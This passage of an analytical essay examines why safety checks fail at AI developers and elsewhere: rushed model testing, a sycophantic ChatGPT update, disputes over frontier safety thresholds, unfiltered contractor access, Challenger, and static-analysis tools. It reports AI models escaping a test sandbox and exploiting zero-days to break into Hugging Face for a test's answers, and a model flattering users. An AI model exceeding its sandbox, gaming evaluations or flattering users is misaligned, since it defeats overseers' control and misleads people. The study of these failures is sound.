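| Anthropic's biological filters, May 2025 to April 2026 | Switched off for contractors, unnoticed | Admitted |

The table is a poor guide to which company behaves worst. Anthropic publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own failures, and a company that published nothing would appear here only if someone leaked information about its failures.

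### A test in India without the board's approval

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review major new models before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that the test had used an early version of GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not waited for the board's approval.

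Microsoft at first denied that the trial had involved any OpenAI model, then confirmed that small Bing tests had mixed in answers from an early version of GPT-4. It acknowledged that the board had not reviewed these tests beforehand, but said the board had approved them later. The trial therefore bypassed the review outright, though it is unclear who at Microsoft decided to start it or whether that person knew about the rule.

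OpenAI's own directors apparently learned of the breach by chance. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting of about six hours and asked about the breach, which nobody had mentioned in the meeting. A joint board is weak in this situation because the company that wants to launch also controls the launch, and its partner may not know it has launched.

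### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI's safety framework in 2024 required tests for dangerous abilities and allowed a release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower, but it set no minimum time for the tests. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that safety staff had to test GPT-4o in about a week to meet the May launch date set by the company's leaders. Employees had received invitations to a launch party before the tests began. One employee told the newspaper that the company had essentially failed at its own process.

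OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to work, and that the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" in its published results, so the launch formally met the rule.

Both accounts could be true. A team may run every test in a week and still have no time to repeat a surprising result or try harder to draw out a hidden ability. The party invitations show that the company had set a date before it had any results, which is good evidence of pressure. But the company could still have canceled the party after a bad result, so the invitations don't show that anyone would have ignored one.

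### Testers who thought the model felt "off"

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days and published an account of what had gone wrong on 2 May.

OpenAI's staff had put the update through the usual steps: automated tests, safety tests, hands-on checks by experienced testers and a small trial with real users. The automated results looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the new version, but some of the expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. None of them had identified flattery as the problem, and OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, although some of the company's researchers were studying related issues. OpenAI decided not to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions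 alone, and later called this the wrong decision.

The testers had done their job, but under the process a vague unease could not stop a launch when the figures were good. Those figures were also less independent of the model's training than they looked. OpenAI thought additional training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped cause the flattery. People tend to like flattery, so a trial that measured whether users liked the model would probably reward the same fault.

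OpenAI then began requiring explicit approval of a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if nobody could measure them precisely and the user trial had gone well. The company also promised tests for flattery, an early trial for volunteers and public notice of smaller updates. The best evidence that the new rule works would be a launch that OpenAI delayed because its testers were uneasy about a model with good scores.

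### Two readings of one clause

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity in the company's framework, which means it might help cause significant damage through hacking. The framework called for special safeguards for that category, meant to prevent models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

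The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI argued that the clause applied only to a model that combined High cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods (Nolan, 2026).

| What the model can do | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
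|---|---|---|
| High cyber risk, no long-range autonomy | Special safeguards | No special safeguards |
| High cyber risk and long-range autonomy | Special safeguards | Special safeguards |

OpenAI broke its rule under the Midas Project's interpretation, regardless of how autonomous GPT-5.3-Codex was. OpenAI interprets the rule differently, so that whether it complied depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy. The company said the model had shown none in substitute tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

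OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Readers learned how the company interpreted the rule from the safety report released with the model, which also announced that the model had passed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified it before the release regardless. This criticism is more persuasive because it holds even if the drafters always intended OpenAI's interpretation.

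The dispute had legal consequences because a California law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Anthropic dealt with a similar uncertainty differently that month. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold would have required the company to set out the model's misalignment risks (the dangers of a model pursuing its own aims) and its defences against them. But Anthropic conceded that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgment than it liked. For that reason, it had promised at its previous major launch to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on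 10 February. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that crossing the threshold would have required, without having to settle whether the model had crossed it.

### Had OpenAI's models become "Critical"?

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. They reached the internet by using a previously unknown security flaw (a zero-day).

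OpenAI's framework has a category above High, called "Critical". A model belongs in it if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended real systems
- devise and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target after receiving only a general goal

If a model reaches that level, OpenAI's policy is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that are good enough.

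In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) reported that several safety experts thought the models had met the definition. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said a plain reading suggested they had, since they had spent a weekend trying different attacks and combining several zero-days. He said the best argument against this was that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and the ones the models used may not have included the most severe kind, such as a flaw that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

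The first test also concerns many systems, but the models are known to have broken into one company. The second needs only one target, but someone has to judge whether the attack was new and the target well defended. A definition that leaves this much to judgment does little to constrain the company applying it, particularly when deciding that the definition was met would mean stopping work on its best model.

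OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it considered the models Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review that involved outside advisers and its own Safety and Security Committee.

Johnston's second complaint is harder to answer. In February, OpenAI had said that the special safeguards applied to a High-risk model with long-range autonomy. It was already treating GPT-5.6 as High, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. So even under OpenAI's narrower reading, the safeguards seem to have been required. OpenAI said the monitoring was missing because it had underestimated the unreleased model. If that is right, this was a misjudgment rather than a deliberate exemption.

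By August, OpenAI was more cautious. It slowed the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In February, it had gone ahead because its tests had not shown a dangerous ability. Holding back until tests can rule out such an ability is safer when the tests are weak, but slowing a release is still a much milder step than the halt in development that the framework prescribes for a model that has reached the Critical level.

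### Anthropic replaces its promise to pause

Anthropic openly replaced one of its rules, whereas OpenAI argued over what its rule meant. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included a promise to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contained that general promise. Anthropic instead promised to publish regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of detailed safety goals. According to Time magazine, it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

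Anthropic gave several reasons. It said that tests had become too imprecise to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to regulate, and that some of the strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve alone. It also argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

This argument is strongest if competitors would carry on regardless, because Anthropic would then lose its position by pausing and might do little to reduce the total danger. But a promise to pause can be useful before anyone has to keep it. A company that must stop if its safeguards are late has a strong reason to start building them early, and its rivals or a government may be more willing to accept a limit that someone else has already accepted. The new version weakens both effects, even if Anthropic is right that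 pausing alone would achieve little.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the research group AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. In her view, the policy had always focused too much on distant catastrophes and too little on harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors.

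In April 2026, after readers had asked for clarification, Anthropic added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. It used that freedom in November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models. Unlike a duty, however, a freedom to pause doesn't require the company to do so when a pause is expensive and its leaders don't want one. Pausing a release also doesn't necessarily pause development. In August, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, an unreleased system that its staff were using internally and that was somewhat more capable than its best released one.

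### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

Anthropic also reworded the thresholds that trigger extra precautions and lists the changes near the start of its August 2026 Risk Report. One threshold, for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, previously covered AI that could "significantly help" people who wanted to make them. From May 2026, it covered AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts.

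The timing invites suspicion. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that Anthropic concluded in its August report that its models might give such people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the old one. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger that worried it. That may be true, since a model that saves an expert some time is less alarming than one that replaces the expert, but a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of the old wording would probably say the same thing.

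An earlier change, in April, is easier to defend. The threshold for AI research had referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean either that AI systems as a whole would improve twice as fast or that researchers would get twice as much done. Anthropic chose the first meaning, which is harder to meet if doubling researchers' output does not double the rate of progress, for example because researchers have to wait for computing power.

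The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects leading developers to change a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on a plainly dangerous model even if it technically stays below the threshold. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions have mostly been good, but objects that this approach defeats the thresholds' original purpose, which was to agree in advance that a certain result would lead to a certain action. He would let companies relax a rule, but would require much stronger reasons when a model is about to trigger it.

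His criticism matters to the public because, if a company can adjust its safety thresholds using its own judgment, outsiders have to trust that judgment with less information than the company has.

### Filters that never ran for 50,000 contractors

From May 2025, Anthropic released its most capable models with classifiers, smaller AI models that read conversations as they happen and block dangerous material about biological weapons. In a report on its safeguards that month, Anthropic stated that some users could have access without this filtering. Under its earlier plans, the company would make up for the missing filter by vetting how trustworthy a partner was and what the partner wanted to do.

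In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the classifiers had not blocked anything on its human feedback platforms until April of that year. Contractors on these platforms talk to models and judge their answers to help the company train and test the models. About 50,000 people had access over the 11 months and produced about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations, not just rate answers from a fixed list.

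A single setting caused the gap. Normally, when a classifier detects dangerous content, the system stops the answer and records a flag that staff can examine later. Traffic from the feedback platforms carried a label intended only for internal use, which turned off the blocking. The Next Web and *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, both report that the label also prevented the system from recording any flags or sending them to reviewers. The conversations were saved, but anyone looking for misuse would have had to search the raw transcripts.

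Turning off both functions removed the two most likely ways of noticing the mistake. The contractors had no blocked answers to complain about. The reviewers received no flags from these platforms, which would have looked the same as 11 months without misuse. If the label had turned off only the blocking, red-teaming on the platforms would probably have produced many flags, and someone might have asked why those answers had got through.

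The contractors also lacked the vetting that was supposed to replace the filter. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, had screened them, and the company acknowledged that many vendors could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers it planned for. It thought such an attacker could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at a vendor before April 2026. The 50,000 outsiders got unfiltered access because their traffic carried a label designed for people the company trusted, and nobody appears to have decided that they should have it.

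Once it knew about the gap, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything that people had typed on the platforms during those months. The search produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts:

| Source of the transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | Not stated |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
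| Everything else | 62 | All |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a handful of conversations dealt with knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and, it reasoned, an amateur would need sustained help over weeks to make a biological weapon.

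This is reassuring, but less so than it first appears. Anthropic itself thought an attacker might have disguised misuse as a red-teaming job, and staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in that category. If ten of the 378 had been genuine attempts at misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all ten about 43% of the time. Short conversations are also less reassuring when one person can have many of them, and the contractors averaged around 2,660 exchanges each.

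In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had broken the rules by exploiting a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most powerful models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of finding out. The contractors had not reached its core networks, customers' data or the files that make up the models.

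Anthropic concluded from the filter gap that it was now more likely to have other, similar problems it did not know about. It also corrected its previous Risk Report, from February, which had rated the relevant risk as "very low" while the filters were still off. It now says the rating should have been "low", because the February assessment had not considered the feedback platforms. The company said it disclosed such failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps.

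### The smaller lapses of October 2024

Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, in October 2024, had found much less serious problems. Two of them, the tests that finished three days late and the replacement of some test tasks, were largely matters of timing and wording. The review also listed two weaknesses in the tests themselves.

Some tests had left out basic methods for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking the same question several times and keeping the best answer, or having the model reason step by step. This was probably the most important of the four lapses, because a model that seems harmless when tested without these methods may be more capable when a determined user applies them. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models, and began to track such omissions.

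The other weakness was that the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy called for. Tests were supposed to give warning well before a model became dangerous, with a buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. The company said nobody could yet predict abilities that precisely and it had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded partly by changing the policy's text. In the fourth, the missing test methods, it mainly changed its practice. The company said it had learned that it needed more flexible rules and a better way to track whether it followed them.

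This kind of tracking compares what staff did with what the policy required. It can reveal a late test because the policy sets a deadline. It might not have revealed the missing filters, because the company had a rule about filters and had filters that worked for its customers, but had left the contractors' platforms off the list of places to check. To find that gap, someone would have had to list every route by which a person could reach a model and send a forbidden question through each one to see whether it was blocked.

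## How much of this does friction explain?

If friction is the main reason people skip security steps, its effects should be recognisable at AI companies too. The table lists five predictions about AI safety gates, based on research on office workers and programmers, and compares each with the evidence from AI teams and companies.

| Prediction | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow checks that come late lose most near a deadline | OpenAI's staff had about a week to test GPT-4o before a fixed launch date, and responsible AI staff elsewhere describe rushed reviews | Supported, mostly by insiders' accounts |
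| Effort goes to the visible part of a check | One team filled in its template afterwards to show clients, and ethics staff found it easier to get a problem measured than fixed | Supported |
| Teams that see no risk in their own product disengage | A data scientist said at once that a project raised no concerns, and vivid stories of harm made practitioners think for twice as long as plain ones did | Supported |
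| Blocked teams invent substitutes | Common among office workers, but nobody has documented it in an AI team facing a slow gate | Untested |
| Training alone changes little | Teams largely ignored templates despite training and coaching, but many programmers lacked safeguards they had never heard of | Partly supported, partly contradicted |

Nobody has published release records that show whether AI teams skip a check more often in the last week before a launch than in the first.

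A data scientist skipped parts of a template but completed the part that helped with their current task, which counts against the prediction about visible work. Whether the work is useful to the person doing it may matter as much as who will see it.

An experiment provides evidence of disengagement, but only weak evidence that friction causes it. A team that sees no danger in its product has little reason to complete even a one-minute form.

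How much training helps depends on what people already know. The students who installed dangerous phone apps already knew which ones to reject, so more training would probably have done little for them. It might do more for the programmers who had never heard of a precaution.

Even the supported predictions don't show how much friction explains, because a different cause could produce the same signs. If a director sets a launch date that leaves no time for repairs, staff will rush their reviews near the deadline no matter how well the forms are designed.

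### What one person's costs leave out

The compliance budget describes how a single employee decides whether to take on another task. It takes the deadline and the rule as given, so it can't explain who left the employee so little time. It also can't explain how a fault that alarmed everyone in January comes to seem routine by June even though nobody has skipped a step.

The best-known study of that second problem concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing the crew. O-rings, the rubber-like seals in the joints of its booster rockets, had failed in the cold. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had objected to launching at such low temperatures, but NASA managers went ahead. A presidential commission portrayed the managers as having knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule.

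The sociologist Diane Vaughan at first believed this too. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recounts that she chose the case as an example of misconduct and began with the three most controversial apparent breaches of the rules. She found that NASA's staff had followed the rules in all three.

The commission had been particularly angry about waivers. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and a manager then waived it before each remaining flight that year. At NASA, a launch constraint required an extra review, and a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed that review. Commission members mistook the constraint for a ban on flying and thought the manager had ignored it. Staff had used the waivers as the rules intended, and each waiver recorded the reason for the override.

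### How a fault becomes normal

Vaughan reconstructed nearly a decade of decisions about the boosters from NASA's archives. The same sequence recurred from launch to launch:

1. Engineers found unexpected damage to the O-rings after a flight.
2. They formally recorded it as a possible danger.
3. They analysed the evidence.
4. They formally classified the damage as an acceptable risk.
5. The shuttle flew again, and its safe return turned their decision into a precedent for the next one.

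Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. Engineers compared new damage with what they had accepted last time, so they gradually accepted more.

Suppose the red team in the launch example makes 1,000 attempts to get a customer's address out of each new release. Two attempts succeed in spring, and the company accepts this as a small risk. Over the next three releases, the number of successful attempts rises to three, then five, then eight. Each time, the reviewer sees a modest increase since the last approved version and no complaints from customers, and approves the release. The company now accepts four times the leakage it accepted in spring, even though the file for every release is complete.

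Precedent explains how NASA's standard moved, but Vaughan gave two more causes for why it kept moving. One was pressure from politicians, who had cut the shuttle's budget and made efficiency the measure of success, so managers and engineers regarded compromises between cost, schedule and safety as ordinary work. A booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took up far more of the working day than O-rings. If a parachute failed, NASA lost an expensive booster in the sea, whereas eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

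The other cause was the way information was passed on, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. NASA reviewed each launch at four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. At the top, the review covered two pages in ten minutes and left out the doubts and contradictory data. Outside safety regulators visited infrequently and heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers already considered it serious.

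NASA's reviews involved friction too. One manager said of the paperwork as launches became more frequent, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff." But the staff did carry out the reviews, and quicker reviews with the same standard would have produced the same wrong answer sooner. Vaughan concluded that conformity caused the Challenger disaster. She also argued that dismissing the managers would not prevent another, because their successors would face the same pressures. In her 1996 book, she warned that NASA was again cutting budgets, and a second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in February 2003.

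Vaughan studied a single agency, and one correct warning doesn't prove her theory. She could study it because a presidential inquiry had forced it to hand over its records. No outside researcher has comparable records from an AI company, so outsiders can't say how often AI developers normalise faults. The thresholds that Anthropic reworded as its models approached them are an imperfect parallel, because Anthropic published the changes and argued for them, whereas NASA's engineers apparently didn't notice how far their standard had moved.

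### How work drifts towards danger

Work can also drift away from a standard that hasn't changed. Jens Rasmussen, who spent decades studying industrial safety at a Danish national laboratory, explained how in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured work as moving inside a space with three boundaries. If it crosses the first, the company goes out of business; if it crosses the second, staff have more work than they will accept; and if it crosses the third, the work is no longer safe.

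The drift begins because no rule settles every detail of a job. Staff try small variations and tend to keep the ones that save effort, while managers push for the ones that save money. Both pressures move the work away from overload and bankruptcy, and so towards the limit of what is safe. At first nothing bad happens, because a well-designed system has several defences and losing one usually has no visible effect. Eventually someone does something ordinary when the other defences have gone too, and an accident follows.

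Rasmussen gives the example of a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. People responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and timetable had each tried to save money in their own department, and none could see how much the others' decisions had reduced the ship's stability and the crew's room for error. In the launch example, the product manager and the red team might each take a shortcut that is safe only if the other doesn't. The product manager might answer the questionnaire quickly, expecting the red team to catch any leak, while the red team skips the customer database because the product manager wrote that the model can't read it.

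Friction is therefore only half of the pressure in this model. If a company makes a check easier, managers can still use the time saved to launch sooner. Rasmussen warned that people often adapt to a wider safety margin until they have used it up, as could happen in the launch example. With a five-day test, a serious fault delays the launch from day 15 to day 21. If the company cuts the test to two days without weakening it, the team can test, repair the fault, test again and get the director's signature by day 15, so the engineers no longer have a reason to skip the repeat test. But if the director sees that a faultless release would now be ready on day 12 and promises the client that date, a serious fault will make the team three days late and again give the engineers a reason to skip the repeat test.

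Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter the drift, but only while the company kept them up. He had more hope for making the boundary visible to the people working near it and letting them practise dealing with it.

His model is hard to test. He measured neither pressure, and he drew on disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, which don't show how many organisations drift for a while and then correct themselves. The model is more useful as a guide to what a company should look for. A company could find drift by comparing what its staff do with its current standard, and normalised deviance by comparing that standard with the original one.

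### Competition between developers

Managers who press for speed are often themselves under pressure from rival companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI developers to the players in the prisoner's dilemma, a problem from game theory. In the invented version below, each company scores from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with company A's score first.

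| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A scores one point more by racing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had slowed down. A promise to slow down doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking it.

The result changes if companies fear an accident enough to prefer a shared slowdown to winning. If racing against a slower rival is worth only 2.5 instead of 4, each company does best by slowing down when it is confident that the other will, and by racing when it isn't. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Companies in an assurance game need a reliable way to check on each other, while companies in a prisoner's dilemma also need a penalty for cheating.

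Anthropic has written this reasoning into its rules. An appendix to its Responsible Scaling Policy lists commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate the company's AI research or dramatically speed up AI progress:

| What Anthropic knows about competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
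| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, have strong safety measures | To delay as needed until it at least matches their safety |

Neither promise applies if one close rival is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. That is probably the most likely situation in a race, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell. When neither promise applies, Anthropic may pause but doesn't have to.

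The older versions of the policy also made allowances for competitors' behavior. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" caused by a reckless rival. The second version widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic also said in 2026 that its old rules had given it a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This is also friction, but it falls on the whole company, and the people who want to avoid it also interpret the rule.

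### The calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, staff at the leading AI developers said publicly that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. In signing "Pacing the Frontier", they also asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

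In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then called for a slowdown in AI development (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes wide support from major developers but mixed reactions from policymakers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that improves AI. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposal was received coldly outside Anthropic.

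These appeals are good evidence that industry leaders feel pressure from rivals, but weaker evidence that the pressure leaves them no choice, since an executive who wants to keep going has a strong incentive to say it does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei's company was winning that race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

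Developers have slowed down alone, at least briefly. Axios reported that Altman said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training its own models. In November, Anthropic postponed a main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh's *AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, although Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much delay Anthropic will accept alone and how much it will accept only if its rivals must do the same.

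Competition can also improve safety. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible, particularly for practices that take little to adopt, but it is his account of his own strategy.

The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. In September, six companies signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding". Credible evaluators might be enough to make such an accord work if developers are in an assurance game, but it would also need penalties if they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

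### Does "friction" excuse the people in charge?

A critic could object that blaming tedious forms and drifting standards excuses executives too easily. Basu notes that on the day of the White House accord, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, someone had done the safety work and reported the result, and executives chose not to act on it.

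The documented company cases mostly support the critic. Leaders set GPT-4o's launch date before the tests began, OpenAI released the flattering update despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic's leaders replaced the promise to pause. Microsoft's test in India is the only case in which somebody may simply have avoided a slow approval. But the cases that become public tend to concern important models and senior people. An engineer who skips a repeat test on a shop's chatbot rarely makes the news. So friction may explain much of what happens in ordinary product teams but little of what has gone wrong in public at the largest developers.

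Hindsight can also make a decision look more deliberate than it was. Vaughan found that 15 working engineers took part in the discussion on the eve of the Challenger launch. Of these, the commission called only the seven who had opposed the launch to testify, which made the night look like a contest between good engineers and bad managers. But pressure alone isn't a complete explanation either. When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people in it, Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His complaint is fair, because pressure can explain why many people in a manager's position would make the same decision, but not why Boisjoly argued against the launch under much of the same pressure.

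Both causes can also affect the same launch. In the invented example, either a shorter test or a later date would have removed the engineer's reason to skip the repeat. The director is responsible for the date, even though the engineer broke the rule.

Each cause calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | What might help | What would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| The check takes too much of the staff's time | A quicker or earlier check, or paid hours for it | More reminders |
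| The accepted standard has slipped | A reviewer from outside the team who compares each result with the original standard | A shorter form |
| Several people have each weakened a safeguard | One person who can see the state of all the safeguards | Disciplining whoever acted last |
| A leader overrules or rewrites the check | Limits on who may do so, and a duty to tell the board or the public | A quicker test |
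| Rivals gain when one company is careful | A common rule that outsiders can verify and enforce | One company's promise |

Making a form easier doesn't stop an executive from overruling it, because a form only gives information to the person who decides. Shortening it saves time only for the people who fill it in. A clearer form helps if the executive would have stopped the launch after understanding the danger. Otherwise, the company has to change who makes the decision or the consequences of a bad one. That is why, in the interviews with AI ethics staff, a lawyer who declared something a legal requirement could succeed where other objections had failed.

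The opposite mistake is to give the board more power and leave the check unchanged. In the launch example, a rule that only the board may shorten the red-team test would stop the director from cutting it to two days to please the client. But the test would still take five days, and an engineer who found a fault on day 13 would have the same reason to skip repeating the test.

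## Which checks do developers follow because they fit the work?

Developers often skip even the many safety checks that take minutes rather than days. Whether they act on a quick check can depend on whether they get the result while they are still working on the relevant code. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Facebook, where programmers ignored a bug-finding program's warnings until the company delivered them at a different time.

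### One program, two ways to deliver its warnings

Static analysis tools look for faults in code without running it. Facebook's tool Infer looks for errors that could crash the company's phone apps, among other faults. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Infer team initially ran the tool every night on all the Android app's code. The team read the results and assigned 20 to 30 faults to the programmers who seemed best placed to fix them. The programmers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false alarms.

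The team then moved Infer to code review, where colleagues comment on a programmer's change before it joins the main code. Infer analyzed each change and posted its warnings among those comments. The analysis and its false-alarm rate stayed the same, but programmers now fixed more than 70% of the faults it reported. Facebook's engineering post on Infer gives a fix rate of around 80%.

Facebook's programmers gave two explanations. The first was the effort of switching between tasks. A programmer who receives a list of warnings in the morning has to put aside the current job, recall other code and then return to the job. During code review, the programmer is already thinking about the relevant code. The second was relevance. The person who wrote a faulty line may have left the company, and whoever receives the warning instead may never have worked on that part of the app. A warning about a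 change submitted ten minutes ago nearly always reaches the right person.

Infer had to be fast for this to work. Distefano and colleagues thought a result that took an hour or more could arrive too late to be part of the review. Infer took about 15 minutes on average to examine a change, compared with more than an hour for a whole app. It also normally reported only faults that the change had introduced, so programmers were not held responsible for their predecessors' mistakes.

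### What else could explain the difference?

This was a before-and-after account by the people who built the tool, not an experiment, and the low rate comes from only 20 to 30 assigned faults. The two sets of faults also differed, since those on the nightly list were in code the company already used, while those in code review were new.

A survey at Google suggests that the timing of a warning matters a great deal. Engineers there considered 74% of the faults they met while first building their code to be real problems, compared with 21% of those in code they had already submitted. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, which reports the survey, calls this the "survivor effect". Testing and code review have usually caught the serious faults before code is submitted, so the remaining ones are often harmless. Facebook's programmers may therefore have had good reason to ignore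 some of the list. New faults also take less work to fix, because nobody has to test and release the code a second time. Colleagues can see an unanswered warning in a code review, which may shame some people into dealing with it.

A fairer test would use only new faults and report them to some programmers at once and to others the next morning. The gap would probably shrink, but a change from almost zero to 70% is very unlikely to disappear.

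Other figures from Facebook show that timing is only part of the explanation. Programmers fixed only about half of the faults that Infer found in code that runs several tasks at once, even though these warnings also appeared in code review. They said they valued the warnings because such faults are hard to track down.

Lists can also work if going through them is somebody's job. Facebook's security engineers use a tool called Zoncolan, which searches more than 100 million lines of code for security weaknesses. They separate the real problems from the false alarms in its list for existing code and send the product teams instructions for repairs. In six months, Zoncolan caught 211 severe weaknesses during code review and another 122 in existing code. The Android programmers had a similar list, but going through it was not part of their job.

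### Google's three failures

Google had even more trouble with a tool called FindBugs, as *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes:

| What Google tried | What happened |
|---|---|
| A web page listing the faults from each night's search (2006) | Few engineers visited it |
| Bug reports for the most important faults, and a week in which hundreds of engineers reviewed warnings (2009) | They reviewed 3,954 warnings and fixed 640 of the faults, or 16% |
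| Comments in code review (ended in 2011) | Engineers lost confidence because of false alarms, and personal settings meant that colleagues saw different results |

The last attempt showed warnings at the same point in the workflow where Infer's had succeeded, but good timing did not make up for warnings that engineers didn't trust.

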